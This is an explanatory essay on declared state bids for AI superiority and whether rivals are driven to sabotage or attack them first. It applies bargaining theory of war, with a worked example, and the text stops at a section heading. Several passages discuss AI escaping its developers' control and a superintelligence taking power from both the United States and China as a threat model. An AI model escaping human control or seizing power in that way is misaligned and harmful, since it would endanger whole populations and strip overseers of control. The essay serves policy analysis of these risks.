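# Declared bids for AI superiority and the incentive to sabotage them first

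## What counts as a bid for AI superiority

A bid for AI superiority is an attempt by one or more states to build artificial intelligence so far ahead of everyone else's that they could dominate their rivals. Since 2024 a US president, a commission that advises Congress and the head of a large AI company have all publicly argued for something close to this. Their statements raise an old strategic problem, because a government that expects to lose its security once a rival's project succeeds has a reason to wreck the project before then. A 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) holds that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Whether it could, and whether a government's reason to attack is strong enough to act on, depends first on what the bidder has announced.

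### Basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks.

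Intelligence recursion means fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. If it worked, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, because the leader's systems would be improving faster than anyone else's. How much faster is a matter of guesswork, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has changed his guess. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he wrote that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was warning of a "runaway advantage" that would make the leading country hard to catch.

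A decisive advantage is a lead that lets its holder impose its will on rivals, including nuclear powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a strategic monopoly and distinguish it from subnuclear dominance. An AI-built cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure would give only subnuclear dominance, since the victim would still have its nuclear missiles. A strategic monopoly would have to neutralize those missiles too, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher, or by shooting down whatever the victim fired back. These are conjectures about systems that nobody has built. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that no decisive advantage would appear if superintelligence improved military power only gradually, because other states could keep pace with projects of their own.

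Loss of control means a developer cannot direct or stop its own AI system. It is relevant to rivalry between states because an uncontrolled system could endanger countries that had no part in building it.

Three more terms describe what a worried rival might do. A preventive attack aims to stop another state from growing stronger, when that state is not about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon. A state makes a pre-emptive attack when it believes the other side is about to strike. The textbook example is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massed near the border, although historians still disagree about how close Egypt was to attacking. Sabotage is the deliberate disruption of a rival's project, covert or open, by cyber or physical means, as when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges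 at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet was also preventive, because sabotage is a method of attack, while prevention and pre-emption are reasons for one.

Writers on AI often blur the distinction between "preemptive" and "preventive" attacks. Katzke and Futerman, for instance, write of "preemptive" attacks on datacentres and chip factories before a superintelligence exists. By the usual definitions, those attacks would be preventive, and so harder to justify in public.

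### Three marks of a declared bid

A declared bid is a public statement or programme by which a state or alliance seeks an AI lead large enough to dominate its rivals.

A bid for AI superiority aims at dominance, not just competitiveness. Nearly every government wants a strong AI industry, and that goal poses little threat to others. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the prevailing view in US politics was still to keep a general technological advantage over China, which they argued need not involve a race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly encourage states to strengthen their economies and armies with AI, but warn against attempts to gain a strategic monopoly. A rough test is whether the rival could still defend itself and refuse a demand if the plan worked.

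The aim is also public, so other governments can read it, and the leaders who announced it would find it awkward to disown. The speaker's authority matters a lot, because a president can direct agencies, an advisory commission can only recommend, and a company executive's essay doesn't commit any state.

Finally, the declaring country must have plausible means of achieving superiority. If North Korea, which Amodei notes has no significant AI industry, announced that it would dominate the world through superintelligence, other governments would not need to change their plans. They would have reason to if the same announcement came from a country with advanced chips, large datacentres and leading laboratories.

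All three marks come in degrees, and most real declarations are strong on one and weak on another.

### The entente strategy

Amodei, a private citizen, made the most explicit statement of the aim in October 2024, when he proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The strategy was his guess at the time at the best way to keep authoritarian states from setting the terms on which powerful AI arrives. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment.

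The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of powerful AI for countries that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more of the world joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they preferred giving up the competition to fighting a superior foe. He hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

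The proposal plainly aims at dominance. Its means are also plausible, because in 2026 Amodei put China several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. No state backed the proposal, but Katzke and Futerman still cite this passage as the sort of language that gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

Amodei wrote that leading democracies would have the strength to avoid being "undermined, conquered, or sabotaged by autocracies". That protection comes with the lead, so a coalition that is still scaling up does not have it yet, even though its adversaries have already read about its purpose.

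Supporters of a bid for AI superiority point to how bad the alternative could be. Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and argues that a state without one would be as helpless against a state that had one as mice are against humans. Nuclear weapons might not protect it, because AI might find missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover might also happen through surveillance and propaganda, with no single moment at which a nuclear response made sense. Other defences, such as drones and better cybersecurity, would work only if they were backed by comparably powerful AI.

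He would also object to a stable balance between several AI powers, because each autocracy could still use its systems to repress its own population more or less permanently. He concludes that a democratic coalition with "predominance" in powerful AI could defend itself and contain autocracies. He thinks democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, so he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

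This is a serious argument, but much of it applies equally well from China's side. A Chinese planner who accepts that no state can trust its nuclear deterrent against a rival's superior AI has the same reason to fear American predominance that Amodei has to fear Chinese predominance. The planner would also find in the same essay a recommendation that democracies equip their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Supporters can reply that democracies are more trustworthy with such power, and perhaps they are, but that is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

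Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group works on AI safety, answered the proposal the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. In his view, researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the probable winner is an uncontrolled machine. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish an actual plan for controlling AGI.

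Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable systems that serve specific goals, under national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

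The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Tegmark says the entente's advocates accept that AI could escape human control but predict that they will avoid it. One reader who commented on his essay thought the main disagreement was whether loss of control is more dangerous than near-permanent authoritarian rule. Neither has happened, so both sides rely on predictions, including Tegmark's claim that China is bound to follow.

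A rival government may not need to settle this dispute, though. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a hurried bid threatens other states whether or not the bidder keeps control of its AI.

### American official declarations

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of economic relations with China, and all 12 members approved the report in November 2024. They asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and for a "DX Rating", the top priority grade in the Pentagon's system for allocating industrial supplies.

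Their definition of AGI is odd because it begins with systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and ends with systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second kind is much closer to superintelligence, and a foreign reader would be prudent to plan for that kind.

Two commissioners defended the idea in an Axios interview, *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken said it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. Asked about loss of control, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead.

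The goal was public and specific, but the declaration was weak as a bid because the commission only advises Congress and controls no AI budget. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged that the racing view had not yet significantly influenced US military and industrial policy. The commission still continued the theme. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commission said in its 2025 report that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy.

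The 2024 report also shows how governments interpret one another's policies. In it, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission said that China's subsidies for chips, batteries, robotics and AI were designed partly to "achieve global dominance in key sectors", and that China aims to displace the United States as the leading global power. Analysts in Beijing who interpreted the commission's own first recommendation the same way would judge American aims at least as harshly.

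The White House followed in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a list of more than 90 policy actions on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Its opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, place the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and state that the country and its allies must win. President Trump goes further in the preamble. In a passage reproduced in Harvard Kennedy School's *What Trump's AI action plan means for US tech leadership*, he calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security and says that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could reshape the global balance of power. Ford's (2025) *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* summarised the policy's focus as American AI supremacy in the race with China.

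On its face this meets all three marks, and it carries a president's name, but the word "dominance" is ambiguous. The plan's opening describes the prize as having the largest AI ecosystem, which would let its owner set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A company that dominates a market leaves its competitors poorer but still in existence. If "dominance" is meant in that sense, the plan is industrial policy in forceful language. Read alongside the preamble's remark about the balance of power, it could be much more than that, and a foreign government cannot tell with confidence from the text which reading is right.

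Trump's remarks in September 2026 left this unclear. The day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked the president whether it should. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026), he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, and that "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Staying ahead is compatible with ordinary competition, but "Whoever wins AI wins" suggests a winner-take-all contest. It is a slogan, though, and he did not say what the winner would do to the losers.

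The American commission that named a goal close to superintelligence had no power to pursue it, and the president, who does have that power, has named a vaguer goal.

### Hard cases

**A company that plans to automate AI research.** Hendrycks and colleagues write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" that eventually aim to build superintelligence are already under way. AI already does some of the work of building AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. In September, according to Common Dreams, Amodei wrote that since about the summer AI systems had increasingly been helping to develop the next generation in his laboratory. Neither report describes a completed intelligence recursion, but a plan to reach one would be public and its means plausible.

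A company's plan would still not be a declared bid, because firms ordinarily try to beat other firms and, as Amodei says, AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. A rival can reasonably infer capability from such a plan, and that the company's home government will have the option of using it, but not that the government has decided to. That decision might leave few outward signs, because the AGI project Kuiken told Axios he wanted would itself consist of contracts with AI companies. Anthropic already supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies. A large government contract with a racing clause would therefore give a rival much stronger evidence of that decision than another announcement about automated research.

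In November 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI. According to Common Dreams, the order describes America as being in a race for global technological dominance and compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

Officials use that comparison to mean a large, fast, expensive national effort. Kuiken used it interchangeably with the Apollo programme, as an example of contracting with industry. But the Manhattan Project also produced a weapon that no other country had, and foreign generals are likely to remember that. A rival can infer from the analogy alone that Washington regards AI as a national priority and will concentrate resources on it. It would need more evidence to infer a bid for decisive advantage, such as signs that the programme's computing power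 was going into ever more capable general systems rather than research on materials or fusion. Even that evidence would be ambiguous, because a general system good enough to automate science would serve both scientific research and a bid for decisive advantage.

**A secret project that a rival discovers** doesn't meet the definition, because nobody has declared it, but it may frighten the rival more than a declared one would. Concealment has innocent explanations, and Hendrycks and colleagues urge developers to guard their models closely against theft by terrorists and other rogue actors. Still, a government that uncovers a hidden state programme has no official account of its limits, and has fresh evidence that the other side wanted to keep it secret. The government can reasonably become more suspicious of the programme's aim while remaining unsure how far the work has gone.

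Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would need to be so large that hiding it is probably impossible, and that other states would normally discover it. Some officials do not intend to wait for that discovery. Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on intelligence agencies to report one day that China was further ahead than they had thought. A declaration makes a state's intent easier to prove, but governments that think this way may also fear a bid that nobody has declared, and possibly one that nobody is making.

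**A coalition that promises to share the benefits** is the entente as outsiders see it. The promise distinguishes it from plain conquest, but its value depends on who receives it. A non-aligned democracy such as India or Brazil could reasonably infer that the coalition wanted it as a partner, and might lose little by accepting. China could not read the offer that way. Amodei made the benefits conditional on support for a strategy of promoting democracy, and he expected adversaries to accept only once they were isolated and faced a superior military. To share in the benefits, the Chinese Communist Party would have to stop competing and support the spread of a system of government that is incompatible with its monopoly on power.

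## Why a rival's expected rise can make attack look better than waiting

Even if the coalition dropped all its conditions and offered China a generous share of the benefits of powerful AI, China would still have to believe that the coalition would keep sharing once it no longer needed China's consent. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a state cannot guarantee that it won't exploit power it will hold later. This problem can lead two governments into a war that neither wants, even if they understand each other perfectly.

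### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments close to war should usually both do better by agreeing to divide what they are fighting over. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. If they split the disputed prize roughly 80 to 20, each gets about the share it could expect from a war, without the destruction.

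The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders ever fail to reach such a bargain. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. The other is that, even with no secrets between them, the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain they both prefer to war, because no court or police force can enforce it.

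A shift in power creates this second difficulty. In each period of Fearon's model, a rising state demands a share of something valuable, and a declining state either accepts or goes to war. Both know that once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state will yield without fighting. The most the rising state can offer today to prevent war is the whole of today's stake. If the declining state's coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of war, even that offer is too small, and the declining state does better by attacking while it still has a good chance of winning.

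A declining state may fear the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of leverage over the Americans. The declining state doesn't have to think its rival is unusually aggressive, either. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in exchange for peace, but a stronger Russia would clearly have been tempted to push harder there, so the promise would not have been credible. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

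Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war and reduced it to one condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stake after subtracting what each side could expect to gain by fighting. The surplus exists because war is destructive, so the more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift needed to provoke it. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the stake's value, Powell's formula implies that the rising state's chance of winning must jump by more than 25 percentage points before an attack makes sense for the declining state, however patient that state is. If fighting would destroy half the value, no jump is large enough.

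Two nuclear powers could easily expect to lose more than half of what they are fighting over. Under the formula, neither then has a reason to attack, provided that an attack would lead to nuclear war. A cyberattack that did not escalate would cause much smaller losses, so the incentive to attack depends heavily on whether the attacker thinks it can keep the conflict small.

### A worked illustration

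This example uses hypothetical numbers and a simplified version of Fearon's model. Two states share a stake worth 1 in each period. The discount factor, d, measures patience. With d = 0.9, a benefit next period is worth nine-tenths as much as the same benefit now, and holding the entire stake forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability p1, and a war in any later period with probability p2. War reduces its payoff by c, once, and the winner keeps the entire stake for good.

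Attacking now is therefore worth p1/(1 − d) − c. If the declining state waits, the best it can get is the whole stake this period, as a concession, followed by whatever its reduced strength can extract. That later amount equals the value of fighting later, or zero if fighting later would be a losing proposition. So attack pays when:

p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d · max(0, p2/(1 − d) − c)

Let the declining state start with an even chance of winning, p1 = 0.5. If war costs 1, attacking now is worth 4.

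| Chance of winning after the fall (p2) | Most that waiting can be worth if war costs 1 | When attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.15 | Never |
| 0.42 | 3.88 | If war costs less than 2.2 |
| 0.40 | 3.70 | If war costs less than 4 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | If war costs less than 4 |

A fall to 0.45 never justifies an attack, because the rising state can concede enough to prevent one. With the loss from war set at 1, the rising state would have to give up 0.85 of the stake this period and 0.35 in every later period. These concessions are large, but the promise of later ones is believable because the declining state could still fight if they stopped.

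After a fall to 0.1, the declining state could not trust the rising state to make those later payments. Both sides would still prefer a lasting deal to war. For instance, if the declining state received 0.45 of the stake in every period, it would get 4.5 in total, compared with 4 from attacking. The rising state would get 5.5, compared with at most 5 from a war. But by the next period the declining state would gain nothing by fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to keep making the payments. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks.

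The cost limit of 4 is high for a total stake of 10. It goes no higher because waiting always secures up to one full period of the stake, so an attack worth less than 1 never makes sense. Deeper falls don't raise the limit, but they widen the gap between attacking and waiting.

A declining state's incentive to attack depends on both how far and how fast its chance of winning falls. If that chance fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05, no step would justify an attack, because the rising state could compensate it for each small loss out of the current period's stake. The same fall in a single step makes war rational at any cost below 4.

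In the model, both states know the odds exactly, each behaves like a single person, and the declining state can only accept or fight. A real government could also spy, find allies or speed up its own programme. The biggest simplification is that the model allows for defeat but treats victory as final. A real strike on an AI project could cost far less than c, but it may fail outright or only delay the work, and so achieve far less than a permanent settlement.

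### What a declaration changes

Announcing a bid for AI superiority changes what a rival expects to happen next. It doesn't change the odds in a war fought today, and by itself it has little effect on the losses such a war would cause.

The expected fall in power is the most obvious part. After reading a plan for multiyear government contracts and top industrial priority, a rival that had assumed a slow commercial contest might lower its estimate of p2 and expect the fall sooner. A slogan without resources behind it should change the estimate much less.

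A declaration can also make the rival more confident in its estimate of the coming power shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a modelling paper, points out that the usual theory assumes states know about power shifts in advance, whereas real governments must estimate them from past and present capabilities. With that uncertainty included, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. In the worked example, the declining state needs more confidence that its position will worsen to justify a war with a higher cost. Suppose it thinks that its chance of winning will either drop to 0.1 next period or stay at 0.5. If the cost of war is 1, attacking is better than waiting when the probability of the drop exceeds one in six. If the cost is 3, the probability must exceed four in nine.

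Intent makes no difference in Fearon's model. He sets it aside to show that the problem remains even when each side knows the other's motives, but he accepts that uncertainty about motives matters in practice. Powell's account of the 1930s suggests how. Britain didn't know how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly sure that they would rather fight him than accommodate him. Learning more about his aims made war more likely. A government that announces a plan to dominate its rivals gives them similar information, though a phrase as vague as "global technological dominance" reveals less.

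The model also shows a gap in the entente's offer. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving up some sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory would sometimes let its neighbours make compensating gains. Amodei's coalition would share the benefits of AI but keep military superiority for itself. China might greatly value the medicines and economic growth, but they would not restore its ability to resist if the coalition stopped providing them.

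### Whether secrecy is more dangerous

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, challenge the idea that open bids are the ones to worry about. They argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide against if it expects a war to follow. Earlier theory treated these shifts as side effects of economic growth that nobody chooses or can call off.

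If a rival could see that decision perfectly, peace would hold, because any state that began a programme large enough to overturn the balance of power would face a preventive war, and so would not begin. When investments can go undetected, a state may hope to present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its adversaries know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the Iraq War of 2003, in which the invaders found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. David Lake, a political scientist who disputes parts of their account of that war, stresses in a reply on The Duck of Minerva that an investment changes the odds of victory only after a delay, which gives the other side time to attack.

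On this view, a declared bid should be safer than a hidden one, and a sensible government would not declare a bid that its rivals were willing to stop by force. Sarah Kreps reaches a related conclusion about AI in the opening essay of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI arrives, when states could easily misjudge one another, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable.

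The argument is good, but it requires much more openness than a declaration provides. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, peace holds because the rival can see the investment decision itself. A speech or an action plan reveals an ambition, but the rival must still guess how far the work has gone, whether a second project exists, and when the window for attack will close. A government that announces its aim but hides its progress could face the risks of both openness and secrecy.

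AI also fits awkwardly into their distinction between growth and investment. A government-funded race to AGI would be an investment that a threat might deter. When companies build more capable systems to sell to businesses, that is closer to ordinary economic growth, and their government may be unable or unwilling to stop them even under threat. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, an earlier summary of the same theory, calls large and rapid shifts from growth alone rare. AI might be one of the rare cases, and the reassuring result about transparency would then not apply to it.

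### Why AI might sharpen the problem

The LessWrong essay applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of war before one state obtains it, though that risk depends largely on speed.

Intelligence recursion, if it worked, could turn a modest lead into an enormous one within a single budget cycle. The other side's power would then fall all at once, as in the bottom row of the table, and no concession made beforehand would be large enough to make up for it. Powell discusses a similar jump in bargaining over territory. As long as each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, the two sides keep adjusting and never fight. War becomes possible when the next concession includes a mountain pass or river line that transforms the balance. If there is a threshold at which AI systems could take over their own development,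 it might have the same effect.

Waiting also looks worse because the rival's victory might be unusually complete. After most shifts in power, the weaker state can still make trouble, which gives the stronger state some reason to keep its promises. A decisive advantage in AI would remove even the weaker state's nuclear threat, leaving it no way to enforce any promise the winner made.

Vulnerable datacentres could make matters worse. If whoever struck first could cripple the other's AI project with little harm to itself, a state that kept talking would give its opponent the chance to strike first. Powell shows that this first-strike advantage also counts as a shift in power, so the same condition covers pre-emptive attacks. Fearon, however, finds that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason that the advantage of striking first made war unavoidable, and he thinks such advantages mostly worsen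 quarrels that have other causes.

Every step of this argument depends on how fast and how large the shift in power would be, and nobody knows either. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to give its developer military advantages but declines to judge how soon it might arrive. If advances came gradually, or several states reached each stage within months of one another, the shift would come in steps small enough for states to handle through bargaining.

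### Fearon on the AGI race

Fearon has since written about AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He doesn't mention his 1995 model there, but he disputes that AGI would cause the large fall in power that the model needs. He thinks AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and that a country that can destroy several of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade and hard to coerce on matters it truly cares about.

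He offers North Korea as evidence. Its economy is tiny compared with those of its adversaries, and the United States has thousands more warheads, yet Washington can neither invade it safely nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail over the side with the better army. In the illustration, AGI might ruin a nuclear power's chances of winning on the battlefield without bringing p2 close to 0.1.

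To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that no one could rehearse. The defender could add decoys or choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because an opponent could smuggle bombs into the country or send them underwater. Fearon notes that if sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal instead.

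Someone can always answer each of these points by imagining a stronger AGI. Fearon replies that a debate isn't useful if it assumes AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. Under that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, at once. Racing to build it first would make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. He treats this extreme form of the commitment problem as a sign that the starting assumption is wrong.

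He also expects delays between an AI system's ideas and their military use, because people still have to build factories, train forces and settle arguments about money. If several states had AGI, he guesses that it would favour defenders on the battlefield, with some exceptions. An early lead might help a state seize marginal territory, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, so his argument doesn't address a rival whose main fear is that the other side will lose control of its AI.

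He concludes that a decisive first-mover advantage is too unlikely to warrant intensive arms racing or attacks on AI projects. His case is strong against a sudden collapse in the security of a well-armed nuclear state, but weaker on what it would cost to prevent one. He acknowledges that new submarines, decoys and delivery systems would be expensive and might bring dangers of their own. Powell's article describes a commitment problem that arises from this kind of expense, in which a state that could deter its rival indefinitely prefers to fight because it would otherwise have to keep paying for deterrence. President Eisenhower never started a war with the Soviet Union, but in 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring it might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship, and might force the United States to consider starting a war at a time of its own choosing.

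Leaders may also act on beliefs that Fearon would consider mistaken. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what decision-makers expect it to do. A government wrongly convinced that its deterrent was about to fail would have the same motive to attack as one that was right. Mueller also raises the possibility that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what they could and then put the technology to use faster than the Americans did. Attacking the American projects would then only damage the work they hoped to copy.

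## From a declared bid to a decision to attack

Any government that learns of a rival's declared bid has to choose between attacking, copying, bargaining and waiting. The argument that it will attack has five premises:

1. Its leaders believe that the technology is close.
2. They expect the winner to gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. They expect the winner to use that advantage against them, or they fear that the winner will lose control of its AI.
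4. They see no better remedy, such as catching up, stealing the technology or bargaining.
5. They judge the cost of an attack bearable.

The leaders have to hold all five beliefs to decide on an attack. If they think it would end in nuclear war, they are unlikely to order it, however much they fear the project. If they think superintelligence is decades away, they have no reason to weigh the consequences of attacking. A declaration mostly supports the belief that the winner would use its advantage against others, since it reveals the bidder's aim but not its progress.

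### Is the technology close?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney considers a scenario in which the United States leads in AI and China is worried about it. He expects China to follow American AI development closely and doubts that American projects are secure enough to prevent it. He also thinks rapid, AI-driven improvement would probably take months to years, long enough for Chinese analysts to notice and for their government to respond.

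The case for an attack depends on improvement coming at a moderate speed. If it came much faster, the project might succeed before China reacted, and if it came much more slowly, the United States might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Katzke and Futerman notice a related difficulty for people who want to race. If other states can see early on that a project will lead to dominance, they have time to interfere with it, so a racer has to hope for a single development that changes the balance of power at once, more like the atomic bomb.

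The main objection is that spying on a project is much easier than predicting what it will lead to. Chinese intelligence might have an accurate picture of an American laboratory and still misjudge what its next system could do. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will scale up to superintelligence. If they are wrong and stay sceptical, the American project could take China by surprise, and China would not attack.

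Uncertainty doesn't always favour waiting. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, on the geopolitical risks of a race to AGI, says uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. But uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger remain unclear.

### Would the advantage be decisive and lasting?

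The best support for this premise is intelligence recursion. Delaney argues that chip production and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so a state that automated AI research first could advance a long way before hitting a limit. It could use its AI to hold back other countries' projects while it built an economic, then an industrial, and eventually a military lead. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, connects this worry to an old idea in nuclear planning, the counterforce attack, in which a superpower tries to cripple its opponent's nuclear forces.

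Fearon's objection that a nuclear power remains dangerous even to a much stronger opponent applies fully here. Delaney similarly points out that an attack that disabled most of an arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Governments can also isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, also consider it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. The leading state would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a level it would find disastrous, which requires meeting many demanding technical conditions at once.

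"Lasting" is a separate condition. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries might expect to catch up eventually, or to gain strengths unrelated to frontier AI. A government that expected to recover after ten bad years would have less reason to risk a war than one that expected to be permanently at another state's mercy.

### Would the winner use it, or lose control of it?

Patell and Guest call the feared outcome "trampling", meaning that the United States would use a decisive advantage from AI to undermine another country's survival. The term covers only this extreme case, so using the advantage merely to demand better trade terms would not count.

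China has some grounds for the fear. Delaney notes that the United States has at times sought to change governments that it saw as a challenge to its core interests. He finds it hard to imagine a promise the United States could make beforehand that would still bind it once the usual international pressures no longer applied. This is the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest split into what they call the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

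To reassure anyone, a US promise of restraint has to overcome two problems. The power shift problem is that the country's present conduct and incentives may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far more power. A financial penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. The type shift problem is that governments change. A president might sincerely promise restraint and then leave office, or come to want more as domination became easier.

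However, a country able to crush a rival might not find it worthwhile. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, under which the United States would be almost certain to win any confrontation, from an overwhelming one, under which it could win while giving up or risking almost nothing. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, a confrontation might divert resources from very rapid economic growth, end profitable trade and put American cities at risk from any Chinese weapons that survived.

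According to Patell and Guest, real adversaries might also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would want to trample them if it did. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that Chinese leaders see an even chance that such an advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States will get it if so, and an even chance that it would then trample China. The overall risk is one in eight. In the earlier illustration, an attack with a cost of 1 made sense only if the chance of a collapse in power exceeded one in six, so by that rough standard they should wait. Leaders who ignored American motives, as Fearon's model does, would put the risk at one in four, which is enough to attack. Even partly persuading China that the United States means no harm could therefore be worth a lot.

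The fear of losing control is different because the bidder's good intentions don't address it. Delaney argues that, for China, a superintelligence that escaped American control and took power from both countries would be no better than American domination. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, arguing only that people who think superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces must accept that an uncontrolled one would also threaten its developer. The theoretical risk of losing control is highest during the rapid improvement that a decisive advantage requires.

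If the Chinese government fears American domination, it can try to build its own superintelligence. But if it thinks nobody can control such a system, a Chinese one would be just as alarming as an American one. It could still attack the American project, or it could bargain for both sides to stop.

### Is there a better remedy?

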